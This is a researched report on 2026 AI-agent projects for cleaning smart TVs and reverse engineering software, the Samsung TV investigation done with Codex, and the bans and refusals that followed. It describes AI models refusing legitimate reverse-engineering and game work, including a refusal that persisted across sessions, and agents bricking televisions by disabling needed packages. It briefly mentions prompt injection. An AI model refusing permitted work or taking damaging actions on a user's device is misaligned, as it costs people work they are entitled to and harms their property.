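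One rival project, dumbtv, promised owners their apps, their HDMI inputs "and nothing else". TechRadar's *‘Your TV should do what you paid for’* lists advertisements, telemetry and Amazon's Alexa assistant among the things dumbtv removes. The project drew far less interest than CleanYourTV. On 21 October, 송 (2026) reported in *스마트TV 광고 떼는 클로드 코드 열풍…조회 620만 속 벽돌 된 TV도 나왔다* that it had 420 stars on GitHub, where users star a project to bookmark it or show approval.

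Published star counts for CleanYourTV conflict badly.

| Date of publication | Stars | Television models covered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October | about 13,700 | – | Huxiu |
| 24 October | 30,900 | 260 | Rijo |
| 23 November | over 10,700 | 107 | Faisal |
| About the end of November | over 62,800 | 529 | Gathin |

Most of the conflict probably comes from old numbers in newer articles. Faisal's count of 107 models falls between the 80 or more that Mehta reported on 20 October and Rijo's 260 four days later, so Faisal's figures were about a month old when they appeared. Huxiu's figure may also have been a few days old, because Huxiu was republishing an article from a WeChat account. The most reliable totals are Rijo's for October, which came from the project's repository, and the one on the project's website, which updates from GitHub every hour.

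Stars do not measure how many people cleaned a television. According to the website, more than 150,000 people downloaded CleanYourTV in its first two weeks, but some of them may never have run it. Faisal reports that a few thousand people cleaned their sets within two days of the post. The firmest evidence is a gallery on the website with 241 entries from owners who had posted their cleaned televisions.

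### Televisions that stopped working

Some attempts failed. Mehta reported that one X user had "bricked" a television, leaving it unusable, and that another had got stuck halfway through changing a Fire TV device with Claude. Faisal describes an agent bricking a set by disabling a package that the television needed. Леви and 송 also mention bricked sets, but several of these reports may come from the same complaint on X.

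The website says that CleanYourTV is safe and that "you can undo it", and promises that a television will go back exactly as it was. Restoring it works only while the television still starts and accepts a connection. If the agent disables something the television needs to start, the restore script presumably cannot connect, even though every package is still in storage.

Smaller faults are possible too. Леви repeats a warning from the site It's FOSS that disabling the wrong component can break the Home button or stop the TV from switching between HDMI inputs. An owner can probably reverse this damage, but may not connect it with something the agent did days earlier.

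There were only a handful of complaints for 150,000 downloads, which suggests that few televisions stopped working, although no one seems to have counted. The risk also varied between projects. CleanYourTV had lists that owners had tried on their own sets, while Khan had tested TV Detox's changes only on emulators, which imitate a television on a computer and can't show how a particular maker's hardware will react.

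Mehta urged extreme caution with sets that don't run Android, such as Samsung's and LG's, and cited an X user who wrote that debloating a Samsung television took brute force and could brick it.

Gathin later added precautions. According to Faisal, the agent now makes a backup before it starts, logs every change and launches other agents to test whether anything has broken. Gathin advised owners to keep bots away from anything they could not do without.

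### Security and warranty warnings

Leaving the developer setting on is a risk. Faisal warns that the connection between computer and television is unencrypted and that any device on the same Wi-Fi can take control of the set. The second claim is probably too strong, because the owner normally has to approve a new computer on the television first. Faisal's advice to switch the setting off afterwards is sensible either way, but it is easy to forget once the advertisements are gone.

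Mehta was more worried about the code. People who vibe-code a program often haven't read it closely, and Mehta thought security was probably their last priority. Mehta also warned of prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in the material an AI model reads change what the model does. Mehta doubted that the developers would maintain these projects for long, although a launcher may stay on a television for years.

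The owner's computer is also at risk, because the owner is pasting a stranger's prompt into an agent that can run programs there. CleanYourTV's code is public, which helps. The website invites visitors to read every line and says more than 440 people already have, but 440 is also its number of contributors. Someone who sent in a list for one television has not necessarily reviewed the rest of the code.

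Mehta also wrote, without quoting any manufacturer's terms, that any change to the original software voids the warranty, and advised owners of newer sets not to try it. On 25 October, Maimann (2026) reported in *People are using AI to ‘dumb down’ their smart TVs* that critics saw easier and safer ways to simplify a cluttered television.

### Reverse Engineer Anything

Another project, Reverse Engineer Anything (REA), was spreading at the same time. Unlike CleanYourTV, it helps a coding agent take software apart. Its GitHub page, morluto's *rea*, describes a tool for investigating anything from an app's behaviour to its compiled code. Some REA users later encountered refusals and bans.

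REA lets a coding agent operate reverse engineering tools and gives it instructions for conducting an investigation, according to Le Fil IA's *REA* (2026), an AI-written summary of a report by the French outlet Next. Reverse engineers already had these tools, which include good decompilers, such as Ghidra and IDA, and others for Android apps and for unpacking firmware, but each takes time to learn.

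The user states a goal in ordinary language, such as working out how an app's search function operates and building an equivalent. The agent opens the program in a suitable tool, gets an overview and examines the relevant parts. InfoQ's *Reverse Engineer Anything Project Brings AI Agents to Binary Analysis* (2026) describes developers using REA to find the code behind a particular feature by tracing which functions call which others. REA is also meant to show the evidence for its explanation, but a user who can't read decompiled code will find that evidence hard to check.

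REA's popularity is even harder to measure than CleanYourTV's. Its developer created the repository in April. Le Fil IA put it at more than 120,000 stars on 12 October, most of them gained since 4 October. InfoQ put it at over 200,000 later in the month. Koebler (2026) counted more than 342,000 on 20 October in *‘Reverse-Engineer Anything’ Is the New Wild West of AI*.

These totals rise over time, as expected, but they fit poorly with a daily figure from the same period. On 11 October, *REA, 클로드 코드와 Ghidra·IDA Pro 잇는 다리로 깃허브 트렌딩 1위 올랐다* (송, 2026) reported that REA had reached first place on GitHub's list of trending projects with about 2,956 new stars in 24 hours. If most of the 120,000 stars arrived in the eight days to 12 October, the average was at least 7,500 a day. Reaching Koebler's total would then have required nearly 28,000 a day. The daily figure may come from an early, slow day.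 REA attracted a lot of attention in October either way, but none of these numbers measures how many people used it or how many of them were working on a television.

### The cloning objection

People soon objected that tools like REA make it easy to copy other people's work. Koebler linked the method to AI-made clones of Adobe's Creative Cloud and Microsoft Office, and to the decompiling of hundreds of video games. In one example, a person who claimed to make guitar pedals wrote on Hacker News that they had decompiled three competitors' products in 72 hours. The poster thought they could in theory put the copied effects in a box and sell them, and that anyone with a Claude subscription could do the same. Koebler did not confirm the story, but it illustrates the concern, since a small company's advantage may lie almost entirely in code that competitors cannot read.

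Mike Nolan, who studies the politics of open-source software, agreed that copying had become much easier but doubted that many companies would rely on the copies. Somebody has to maintain software after it is written, and Nolan thought that many people were making clones for fun. If he is right, Adobe and Microsoft, whose business customers want support, have less to worry about than a guitar pedal maker, whose product may need little maintenance once it works. Luke Dicken, a former head of AI at the games company Take-Two, expected publishers to respond with more intrusive copy protection and more streaming, according to Faisal, since players cannot decompile a streamed game that never reaches their machine.

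Koebler, who called the trend "the plagiarism machine being used for plagiarism", answered the objection in the same article by arguing that owners are taking back control of things they have paid for. People were reviving Lululemon exercise mirrors that no longer worked, removing advertisements from baby monitors and turning smart picture frames into calendars. Koebler thought the software on many of these devices locked away basic functions or added surveillance that should never have been there.

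Both sides are right about their own examples. The owner who revives a dead mirror takes no sales from anyone, but someone who resells a competitor's pedal effects does. How they used the result matters more than whether they used the same tool.

The objection applies poorly to television clean-ups. Koebler's article carried Gathin's picture at the top, but Gathin's agent had not copied Xiaomi's software and had made the new home screen itself. A maker stands to lose the advertising income it expected to earn from the set after selling it. Сизов (2026), in *Люди використовують штучний інтелект, щоб знову зробити свої розумні телевізори дурними*, suggested that the clean-ups could disrupt that business if many ordinary consumers adopted them.

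## The Samsung television investigation, October 2026

CleanYourTV does not run on Samsung televisions, and owners who want to know what data their set sends have to examine its software. On 21 October the X user log4j, an anonymous reverse engineer, wrote that their 2025 Samsung set was showing advertisements that seemed suspiciously relevant. The next day log4j said they had root access to the set. According to Koebler, log4j used Codex for the reverse engineering.

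More posts followed, with screenshots, and the story soon spread beyond them. On 25 October, Borja (2026) reported in the Tom's Hardware article *Cybersecurity bounty hunter says Samsung TVs use AI to record audio* that, according to log4j, the sets recorded sound and screenshots for advertising. The evidence log4j had published concerned the software on what seems to have been a single television, and it supports some of the claims much better than others.

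### From code to data

Most of the published material consisted of the names of software packages, of events that the television can log, and of fields in the messages it can create. To conclude that Samsung receives the data, one would also need to know that the code runs on that model, in that country and with that owner's settings, that it records something when a dog barks or a viewer skips an advertisement, and that the set sends the record to a server. Makers often load the same software onto many sets and switch features on selectively. A function that fails at any of these steps looks the same in decompiled code as one that runs every evening. It may be left over from a cancelled feature or belong to one that was never released.

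A demonstration would require someone to make a noise near a running set, see the counter rise and read the resulting message as it left the television. Anselmi and colleagues could not read such messages because they were encrypted. With root access, log4j was better placed to settle the matter, but Sood found that the screenshots about sound events did not show whether the set had transmitted them, what else it might have sent with them or how long Samsung would keep them.

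The use of an AI agent adds a smaller doubt. Chapados (2026) reports in *Researcher claims to uncover 'evil and clever' spyware hidden in smart TVs* that log4j had dozens of pages of functions to discuss after running the television's code through an agent. An agent can read far more code than a person can, but somebody still has to check its inferences about what each function does. An event's plain name is fairly good evidence of what the programmers meant the event for, but weaker evidence of how often it occurs or who is notified.

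### Barking dogs and crying babies

log4j reported finding a package called "always on voice" that logs and counts sounds such as barking and crying. The counters sit under an event named SOUNDSENSOR_ON, according to Sharma, in *No mic?*. Nearby entries cover the ambient light sensor, the state of a camera and how long the camera has been streaming. log4j said that the set sends these values to one of Samsung's cloud servers.

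Samsung had already advertised the detection itself. Its 2025 Vision AI televisions offer Pet Care and Family Care, which use AI on the set to recognise a barking dog or a crying baby and send an alert to the owner's phone through SmartThings, Samsung's app for connected devices. Samsung says Pet Care works only while the television is switched off. The feature would be of little use to an owner who wants to know whether the dog is distressed while everyone is out if the microphone didn't listen when the screen was dark, although this sounds alarming out of context.

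The new part of Sharma's claim is that Samsung also receives counts of these events without explicitly telling buyers. If the counts do leave the set, they are much less revealing than recordings because they contain no speech. A tally of four crying episodes does suggest that there is a baby in the house, which an advertiser might like to know, but the crying could have come from the television. TechRadar's *A hacker claims Samsung's smart TV software is doing secret reporting* says that Samsung is withdrawing the baby-listening feature partly because it reacted to babies in the programmes people were watching. Sood says low use was another reason. The counters may exist to measure how many people use the feature, and not for advertising, but nobody outside Samsung has shown which purpose they serve.

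log4j was more careful about this than many of the people who repeated the claim. Their notes acknowledge that the counters do not prove the television ever showed an alert, and that they had not traced the whole process. The only outside observation to emerge came from another user, ngxson, who watched a rooted Samsung-type set, one running Tizen, open its microphone for five seconds and then go quiet. ngxson added that an unmodified television might behave differently. Five seconds of an open microphone is hard to square with continuous recording, at least on that set and on that occasion, but it says nothing about what the set did with the sound.

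Samsung had faced questions about its microphones long before. In 2015, it revised its privacy policy to promise that it would collect voice commands only when a viewer pressed a button to make a search and spoke into the remote control (Huddleston, 2015). A bark detector has to listen without a button press. The promise covered voice commands and not other household noises, so the newer features do not obviously break it, but an owner who remembered it might well be surprised by them.

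### Microphones in soundbars

The most widely repeated claim was that a Samsung television without a microphone looks for one in a connected soundbar or Bluetooth device and listens through it. This claim is also among the least well supported. Sood notes that log4j has not publicly demonstrated a television recording through an external microphone, or sending the audio anywhere without the owner's knowledge. Kenney (2026) adds in *Your Samsung Smart TV Could Be Using Other Connected Devices To Spy* that nobody knows whether any of this would happen without consent.

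*Samsung TVs without mics may listen through soundbars, researcher says* (Bradbury, 2026) reports that the package log4j found on their own television used the set's built-in microphone. If so, log4j's claim about sets without a built-in microphone came from reading the code, not from observing the behavior in such a set. Software may also look for a microphone for ordinary reasons. A television with a voice assistant needs to know which attached devices can pick up speech, and it can find a microphone without switching it on.

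Whether Samsung had disclosed the practice depends on how broadly one reads its terms. In *Your Samsung TV Could Allegedly Use Other Bluetooth Devices To Listen*, Bizzaco (2026) found a passage in the SmartThings privacy notice that lets Samsung collect "audio and visual content" when a user connects recording devices to the service. Bizzaco took this to mean that Samsung may be able to use external devices to record some kinds of activity. The wording is probably broad enough to allow this, but most people buy a soundbar to hear films better, and few would think of it as a recording device. The passage also only permits collection, and is no better evidence than the code that Samsung has ever used a soundbar this way.

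### Viewing habits and skipped advertisements

log4j wrote that the television loads a "region specific convolutional neural network", a type of AI model often used to recognise images, and that it follows what people do inside apps. In YouTube, Bradbury quotes log4j as saying, it looks for "videos you watch, ads you skip, progress in a video".

This would go further than ordinary ACR, since no fingerprint library could hold everything on YouTube. A model running on the TV might instead recognise on-screen features, such as a progress bar or a skip-ad button, though that is a guess about the design.

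Samsung says that ACR is optional and can collect viewing history, device identifiers and IP addresses when it is on. Samsung also says it does not record or watch what is on the screen. Both statements could be true if the system identifies a video and then discards the picture. "Viewing history" might even cover a list of YouTube videos, but an owner would probably not expect it to include the advertisements they had skipped.

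The claim again lacks evidence about what data leaves the television. In their 2024 measurements, Anselmi and colleagues recorded almost no ACR traffic from Samsung sets running YouTube, which counts against the claim. log4j could still be right if Samsung has changed the software since then, if the set sends the results to a different server, or if it analyses viewing without sending the results anywhere. Each possibility has different consequences for the owner, and a description of the model is not enough to tell which is true.

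### The home network

log4j also said that the television collected its location, mapped the other devices on the home network and ran a service that analysed local traffic. The press accounts give less detail about these claims than about the microphones, and Sood applies the same caution to them.

Some of this is normal, because a television has to find phones on the network before anyone can cast video from them, and a set that controls household gadgets has to detect them. It would be more serious if the set sent its list of devices to Samsung or inspected traffic unrelated to the television. Samsung's description of ACR, as Sood summarises it, does not mention other devices in the home.

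Gamers Nexus, a YouTube channel that tests computer hardware, worked with independent security researchers on LG televisions that autumn. Notebookcheck's *LG smart TVs caught logging audio with screen off* reports that the sets scanned the local network to map phones and other devices, could capture sound with the screen off, and uploaded data once they were back online. This is better evidence than log4j's because the researchers watched televisions operate and reported uploads. The results make log4j's claims about Samsung more believable in a general way, since they suggest that at least one large maker does something similar, but they are not evidence about Samsung's software.

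### ACR after opting out

On 25 October log4j added that switching off ACR in the settings does not always stop the set from reporting. Kenney writes that Samsung may have "incorrectly implemented" the process. Farooqui (2026) had raised the concern on the Samsung news site SamMobile a day earlier, in *Your Samsung TV might still be sending out tracking data*.

Of the five claims, this one has the most support from other people's work, although the traffic studies disagreed about whether opting out works. log4j worked from inside the television and reached an answer close to the one in *Watching the Watchers*, which is some evidence for the claim.

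The evidence would be stronger if log4j had shown what the reports contained. "ACR telemetry" could include fingerprints, and a set that still sends those after its owner has refused is ignoring the refusal. It could also be a message recording that ACR is off or that somebody opened the menu, which gives the owner much less reason to object. The difference matters particularly in Texas because of Samsung's settlement there.

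Related accusations in two lawsuits remain unresolved. A proposed class action filed in New York in January accused Samsung of recording video and audio that passed through its televisions, including whatever was on the screen when someone used the set as a computer monitor. The case ended in July with a voluntary dismissal. Bradbury reports that a California complaint filed in October accuses Samsung's American subsidiary of not being open about ACR.

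### The case for calm, and Samsung's silence

TechRadar argued on 26 October that the findings were "not as sinister" as people online claimed. It was responding to a Reddit thread that described AI listening for the owner's dog and baby and using the soundbar's microphone. TechRadar said Samsung had advertised the dog and baby detection.

Samsung's advertising of the phone alerts is a good answer to the charge that it hid a listening device, but a weak answer to the charge that it collects the results, because the advertising does not tell owners that Samsung keeps count. TechRadar also accepted log4j's claim that the sets can report barks and cries to Samsung, which the screenshots did not establish.

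Samsung does not appear to have responded publicly to log4j. LG, by contrast, answered similar accusations in September with a statement of some 2,000 words denying that its televisions spied on people (Svetlik, 2026, *Following a damning report, LG releases a 2000-word statement*). LG's critics quickly disputed it. Samsung knows whether its servers receive a count of barking dogs and could say so briefly, although its statement would not have been proof either. No one seems to have published a full independent test of log4j's claims by the start of December.

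For now, a worried owner can take the set offline, as Bizzaco suggests, but will lose its smart features. The LG sets that Gamers Nexus tested uploaded their data when they were reconnected, so if Samsung's sets behaved the same way, the owner would have to keep the set offline.

### The order of the posts

By 26 October a simple version of the story was circulating, and Amador (2026) shared it on Mastodon as an image of someone else's post. According to that post, a person used Codex to discover always-on microphones, network mapping and spyware in a Samsung television, and "a day later, their openai account was banned". Amador commented that people had copied games and software freely, but one person who investigated a television's spyware had lost their account.

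Readers can check this from the posts themselves, because X builds the time of posting into each post's number. Dividing the number by 4,194,304 gives the milliseconds since a fixed moment on 4 November 2010. For the post in which log4j reported the ban, the result is about 503.9 billion, which corresponds to 15:03 UTC on 23 October 2026. *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (VPNLab, 2026) gives the same date. The table applies the calculation to the posts that news articles linked to.

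| Time (UTC) | Post |
|---|---|
| 21 October, 21:06 | log4j describes the closely targeted advertisements |
| 22 October, 15:00 | log4j reports root access |
| 23 October, 15:03 | log4j reports the OpenAI ban |
| 23 October, 18:28 | Marty Bent, a Bitcoin commentator, says Samsung sets have an always-on microphone and ACR |
| 23 October, 21:52 | log4j on viewing habits and skipped advertisements |
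| 23 October, 22:39 | log4j on microphones in soundbars |
| 23 October, 23:57 | log4j on "always on voice" and sound events |
| 25 October, 14:17 | log4j on ACR after opting out |

log4j reported the ban first. The posts about viewing, soundbars and sound events came between seven and nine hours later, and the one about ACR two days later. The phrase "a day later" does fit one pair of posts, since log4j reported the ban almost exactly 24 hours after reporting root access. Somebody may have remembered that interval and attached it to the more famous claims.

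The table may be incomplete. Sharma wrote that log4j had been posting findings since 21 October, and the press reports do not link to a separate post for the claims about location and the home network, so log4j may have made those claims before the ban. Bent's post shows that people were already talking about an always-on microphone some hours before log4j posted about it, though after the ban.

So OpenAI cannot have closed the account in response to the posts about soundbars, barking dogs or skipped advertisements, because log4j had not yet published them. That rules out the theory that OpenAI silenced a researcher for embarrassing a television maker. But OpenAI could still have known about the work, since it went through Codex and its filters. log4j may have made most of the discoveries before losing the account and written them up afterwards. In that case the investigation did come before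 the ban, as the popular version says, and could have caused it.

The dates also count against the popular version's claim that the leading AI companies cracked down on this kind of work after log4j's discoveries. OpenAI had been filtering hacking requests since February, and VPNLab found a Codex user who reported a ban on 12 October after trying Reverse Engineer Anything, nine days before log4j first complained about the advertisements.

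## The blocks, warnings and bans, and what the companies said

log4j was not the first Codex user to report losing an account that month, and most of the people who complained had not been working on a television. Between 12 October and 2 November, Codex users reported two bans, one restricted account and one warning. Claude users reported refusals. By 10 November all the reported bans concerned OpenAI, according to VPNLab.

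A refusal stops only one answer, but a ban also cuts the user off from unrelated work and any credit they have paid for. News reports tended to call all of these measures "blocks". Nobody in the October and November cases clearly described rerouting, in which users are switched to a weaker model without notice. That practice had annoyed Codex users in February.

### Codex: two bans, a restriction and a warning

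The earliest report is from 12 October, when a Chinese-speaking user wrote on X that OpenAI had banned their four-year-old account after they tried Reverse Engineer Anything (REA) with Codex. The post is probably one by Vincent_AINotes that Koebler links to, since that post's ID encodes the same date. VPNLab does not say what the user had asked REA to reverse engineer.

log4j reported the second ban on 23 October. OpenAI's notice cited "Cyber Abuse", and log4j lost about $500 in credit along with some saved-up usage resets, according to 凤凰网's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal. log4j insisted that they had used the account only for reverse engineering their own device locally, and never to find or exploit vulnerabilities. Outsiders cannot check this. Gaining root access to the set probably did involve a flaw, but log4j may have used somebody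 else's published method or done that part without Codex.

Eric S. Raymond, an open-source veteran and author of *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, complained in a post on 25 October. Koebler links to the post as an example of a restricted account, in a sentence about people who had asked Codex to reverse engineer hardware or their own code. It is unclear which of these Raymond was doing, or which of OpenAI's account-level measures he faced.

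The last of the four measures was also the mildest. On 2 November a developer, apparently the X user xodud_rkd, wrote that Codex had sent a "Cyber Abuse" warning after a security review of the developer's own code. Koebler also links to xodud_rkd's post. The developer did not report losing the account.

All four cases rest on what the users wrote. People who have just lost an account have an obvious reason to describe their work as harmless, and OpenAI has not published its side of any of the cases. VPNLab also notes that ChatGPT users had been complaining since early November about accounts deactivated without warning. Nobody has connected those complaints to reverse engineering, but anyone counting angry posts that month could easily have mixed up the two kinds of complaint.

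### Claude Code: refusals

Most of the Claude reports come from forum threads and are less detailed than the Codex cases. A 21 October thread on Reddit's r/Claude forum concerned Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released a month earlier and which many people credited with that autumn's wave of decompiled games. *不能逆向一切了？* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that several users wrote that a guardrail cut off the answer partway when they asked the model to reverse engineer anything protected by intellectual property law. In one example, Claude replied that a safety check had ended the response, and rewording the request did not help.

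A minority in the thread disagreed, saying that Claude had always been erratic at this work because its classifier was so sensitive, and that success was a matter of luck. IT之家 noted that Anthropic had updated several Claude products on the day the thread appeared, and thought there was a fair chance that the company had quietly changed the model. That is possible, but a user who had a few lucky weeks and then several refusals in a row would also conclude that something had changed.

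In a popular post on another forum, r/ClaudeCode, a user announced that "The Dream is dead" and that REA was unlikely to work with Claude. In early November, a user complained in a thread on REA's Discord server that "Claude is refusing to decompile anything". Several people replied that they had run into similar problems. Neither Koebler nor VPNLab says what these people were trying to decompile.

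*Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Claude Code's cyber safeguards flagged anti-cheat code that one developer had written for their own game and a security review that another was carrying out on theirs. It also reports that Claude Code refused game projects from the owner of a small company, Conflict Simulations, under a separate new rule against copying games.

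| Date reported | User | Tool | Kind of work | Measure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 October | Vincent_AINotes (probably) | Codex with REA | Not stated | Ban | VPNLab |
| 21 October | Users of r/Claude | Claude Opus 5.5 | Reverse engineering of protected material | Refusal, partway through the answer | IT之家 |
| 23 October | log4j | Codex | Study of their own Samsung television | Ban | VPNLab |
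| 25 October | Eric S. Raymond | Codex | Hardware or own code | Restriction | Koebler |
| 30 October | Owner of Conflict Simulations | Claude Code | Digital versions of board games | Refusal under the games rule | Constantin |
| By 1 November | Two game developers | Claude Code | Anti-cheat code, security review of own game | Flags from the cyber safeguards | Constantin |
| 2 November | xodud_rkd (apparently) | Codex | Security review of own code | Warning | VPNLab |
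| Early November | Users of the REA Discord | Claude | Decompiling | Refusal | Koebler |
| By 10 November | Poster on r/ClaudeCode | Claude Code with REA | Reverse engineering in general | Refusal | Koebler |

### Televisions among the cases

log4j's is the only case in the table that is known to have involved a television. log4j was studying the set's software, and nothing in the published accounts shows that they had asked Codex to remove an advertisement.

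*Claude Code Now Blocks Replication of Existing Games* (Blake, 2026) says in one sentence that REA users had met refusals on tasks as routine as analysing Windows crash dumps, the files a computer saves when it crashes, or removing junkware from smart TVs. This is the closest thing to a report of a blocked TV clean-up, but Blake does not name a user or describe the request. Even if the sentence is accurate, these users may have been decompiling the TV's apps with REA when Claude refused.

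Blake is also unreliable about what Addy Osmani, an Anthropic employee, said. According to the article, Osmani confirmed that the company's new rule on games had blocked legitimate work, including security research. Leong (2026) reproduces Osmani's post in *Anthropic Clamps Down On AI Game Clones In Strict Claude Update*. In it, Osmani makes no such admission and only invites people to get in touch if Claude turns down a project that is their own.

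*Smart TV Samsunga nasłuchuje szczekania psa i płaczu dziecka*, published in late October by the Polish games site GRYOnline.pl, states in its summary that AI models' safeguards flag conversations aimed at switching off TV tracking. That would mean the filters react to the owner's purpose, which none of the cases in the table shows.

There is no documented case of either company stopping someone who was only removing advertisements. Some owners may have been refused and not reported it. But if the filters had regularly stopped that kind of work, some of CleanYourTV's many users would probably have complained on the project's page or on X.

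### OpenAI: a reply on X and an email

Raymond's complaint drew the best-known response from anyone at OpenAI. Going by the post numbers, he posted it at 23:46 UTC on 25 October, and Tarun Gogineni, who posts as roon, replied 57 minutes later, early on 26 October. Gogineni wrote that "these blocks are mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries". He added that "there is no prohibition against reverse engineering with codex" and that "it's getting fixed".

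OpenAI's published rules confirm that there is no prohibition, but the rest of Gogineni's statement is vaguer. The word "mostly" leaves open the possibility that OpenAI intended some of the blocks, and he did not say which. He also did not say when the fix would come or whether it would cover bans as well as refusals.

This was an engineer's post in an argument on social media, written within an hour of the complaint. Gogineni may well have known how the filters were misfiring, but OpenAI did not issue the statement as its policy. News outlets soon treated it as company policy anyway. VPNLab attributes the statement to an engineer in its text, but the summary at the top of its page reads "OpenAI calls the blocks a mistake". The summary of the International Business Times UK article *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* (Puri, 2026) likewise reports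 that "OpenAI called Codex blocks accidental".

When a post on X later claimed that OpenAI had withdrawn its ban on reverse engineering, Gogineni replied "Good", according to 凤凰网. By his earlier account, there had been no ban. He was probably just welcoming the news that users could continue their work.

The closest thing to a formal statement from OpenAI is an email to log4j, who posted a screenshot of it on 3 November under the heading "Life Update". OpenAI wrote that it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account, apologised, and said log4j could now use its services without interruption. log4j had been locked out for 11 days.

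The email shows that OpenAI considered this ban a mistake. It doesn't explain what went wrong, and it mentions neither reverse engineering nor any change of policy. A filter or a human reviewer may have misclassified the sessions. 凤凰网 acknowledges these gaps but still reports that OpenAI had officially approved any reverse engineering not meant for an attack. An apology to one user cannot support that claim, and OpenAI's rules for unapproved users are more restrictive.

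### Anthropic: a rule about games

Anthropic did confirm one new restriction that autumn, but it concerned video games. On 27 October an X user called Chasm spotted an instruction in Claude Code that told the model not to recreate a specific existing game, even under a new name. Osmani confirmed it on X three days later. For Claude Code running on Opus 5.5, Anthropic had added two sentences to the prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with the user's request. He said this was because using Claude to infringe intellectual property is against Anthropic's usage policy. Original games, games in an established genre and games built from the user's own designs were "meant to keep working".

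This was an employee's post, like Gogineni's reply. Constantin reported on 1 November that Anthropic had made no announcement and that Claude Code's public changelog did not mention the rule.

Users were complaining about refused reverse engineering at the same time, and the two stories became mixed up. On 31 October, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude AI blocks video game cloning and reverse-engineering* suggested that the games rule might explain why Claude was refusing innocuous work with REA. The site's follow-up on 2 November, *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning*, reported the complaints about reverse engineering separately from the limits that Osmani had confirmed. Constantin also treated the flags from the cyber safeguards as a separate kind of block.

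Keeping them separate seems right. Osmani's post does not mention decompiling, firmware or televisions. The r/Claude thread began six days before Chasm found the instruction, and its users described a safety check that interrupted an answer partway through. A model following an instruction in its prompt would more likely decline at the start.

The Conflict Simulations case shows how confusing such an instruction can be. The company's owner makes personalised digital versions of board wargames for clients who already own the games. According to the owner's complaint on GitHub, Claude Code kept doing this work for a while after the rule had reportedly arrived, and began refusing only when the owner asked it to check whether the rule affected their projects. It then kept refusing in new sessions on the same code. Someone in the thread suggested that the project's saved notes or version history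 now contained the refusal, so Claude read it again each time.

The owner contacted Anthropic's support, where a bot replied that the policy applied to every customer without exception. Anthropic later passed both of the owner's support tickets to staff. The owner also filed an appeal and asked Anthropic to aim the policy at real infringement and let professionals verify themselves, much as security researchers already could. One commenter argued that the work was no different from any other reverse-engineered port unless the owner was working for the games' rights holders.

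Anthropic soon adjusted the rule. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic loosens Claude's game cloning ban* reports that Claude would now offer to build an original game in the genre the user had asked for. The change helped some game developers, but not people who wanted to decompile a television's firmware.

Anthropic appears to have made no public statement about that kind of work in response to the complaints. VPNLab notes that the 404 Media report contains no comment from the company. Anthropic's documentation had already warned that its cyber filters would catch some legitimate work, so the silence does not amount to a denial. But users could not tell from the documentation whether anything had changed on 21 October.

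### The 404 Media report and its retellings

On 10 November, Koebler published an article that combined these scattered complaints into one story about AI companies cracking down. Koebler opens by saying that people were hitting guardrails, or having their accounts limited, while trying to revive dead gadgets or "remove surveillance ads from their smart TVs". None of the cases cited in the article involves anyone removing advertisements, and the television example is log4j's.

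One sentence in the article also makes the bans look better documented than they are. It reports that OpenAI banned log4j for violating its rules on cyber abuse, but it links to posts by log4j, Vincent_AINotes and xodud_rkd. The post by xodud_rkd dates from 2 November, the day VPNLab gives for the "Cyber Abuse" warning. A reader who follows the links without translating the posts could count three bans, but the public record contains two bans and a warning.

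Koebler attributed the blocks to "policy tweaks" that protected other large companies. The reports show that some users got worse results than before, but they are weaker evidence of a change in policy, since the only policy change either company had confirmed was Anthropic's rule on games.

The article adds that Decomp.wtf, a project that made it easier to decompile software and games with AI, had shut down in recent days. According to VPNLab, the project's author closed it after objections from the decompilation community, not under pressure from an AI company. The code is still on GitHub under a licence that lets anyone reuse it.

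Later coverage narrowed the story to televisions. According to Puri's headline on 11 November, OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools were restricting users who were trying to remove surveillance ads from their TVs. Koebler had given removing these ads as just one example of what people were doing, alongside repairing abandoned devices.

People on social media had made a similar change two weeks earlier. On 26 October, Amador described log4j's examination of the software as an attempt to remove spyware. The day before, IT之家 reported that some X users blamed Claude's new refusals on a person who had used Claude to modify the firmware behind a Samsung TV's always-on microphone. This was apparently a garbled version of log4j's case, with the wrong company's tool. The dates do not fit either, because the complaints about Claude began on 21 October, two days before log4j first posted about microphones.

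### Accounts restored and the promised fix

log4j's account is the only one that OpenAI is reported to have restored. Even that news travelled slowly. A week after the apology, the opening of Koebler's article described the ban without mentioning that OpenAI had reversed it, and VPNLab wrote that OpenAI had not said whether banned users would get their accounts back. The email quoted by 凤凰网 does not mention the $500 in credit, though the article describes the account as fully restored.

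No published report covers what later happened to the user who lost an account on 12 October, whether OpenAI lifted Raymond's restriction, or whether it withdrew the warning over the developer's own code. By the time OpenAI apologised to log4j, log4j's complaint had spread widely, and a less prominent user may have had more trouble getting a decision reviewed.

That warning, the best available evidence about the fix, came a week after Gogineni wrote that the problem was "getting fixed". If the developer described the work accurately, Codex was still treating harmless security reviews as possible abuse at the beginning of November. OpenAI may have been releasing a fix gradually, or correcting individual accounts while it worked on the filter.

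As of 10 November, OpenAI had not said how many accounts it had banned, restricted or warned over reverse engineering. Coverage of the blocks seems to have decreased after Puri's article on 11 November, and it is unclear whether the promised fix had arrived by the start of December.

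## Whether owners may lawfully take their televisions apart

log4j objected to OpenAI's ban on the ground that they had only examined their own television. Owning the set does not settle whether that is lawful. The maker normally keeps the copyright in the software and licenses it to the buyer, and American law also protects the locks around it. Much depends on what the owner does and why.

### The American ban on breaking locks

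Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law, forbids circumventing a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. A television's firmware is a computer program, which copyright also protects, although Congress was thinking mainly of films and music. The law's text, in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, defines circumvention broadly, to include decrypting, bypassing, removing or deactivating a measure without the copyright owner's authorisation.

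The ban's wording does not refer to later copying, and courts have disagreed about whether a violation requires some connection to copyright infringement. The Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and Reverse Engineering* examines disputes in which a maker of garage door openers and a maker of toner cartridges tried to use section 1201 against competitors. Both lost on appeal in 2004, and the court in the garage door case required such a connection. In 2010 the federal appeals court that covers California rejected that requirement.

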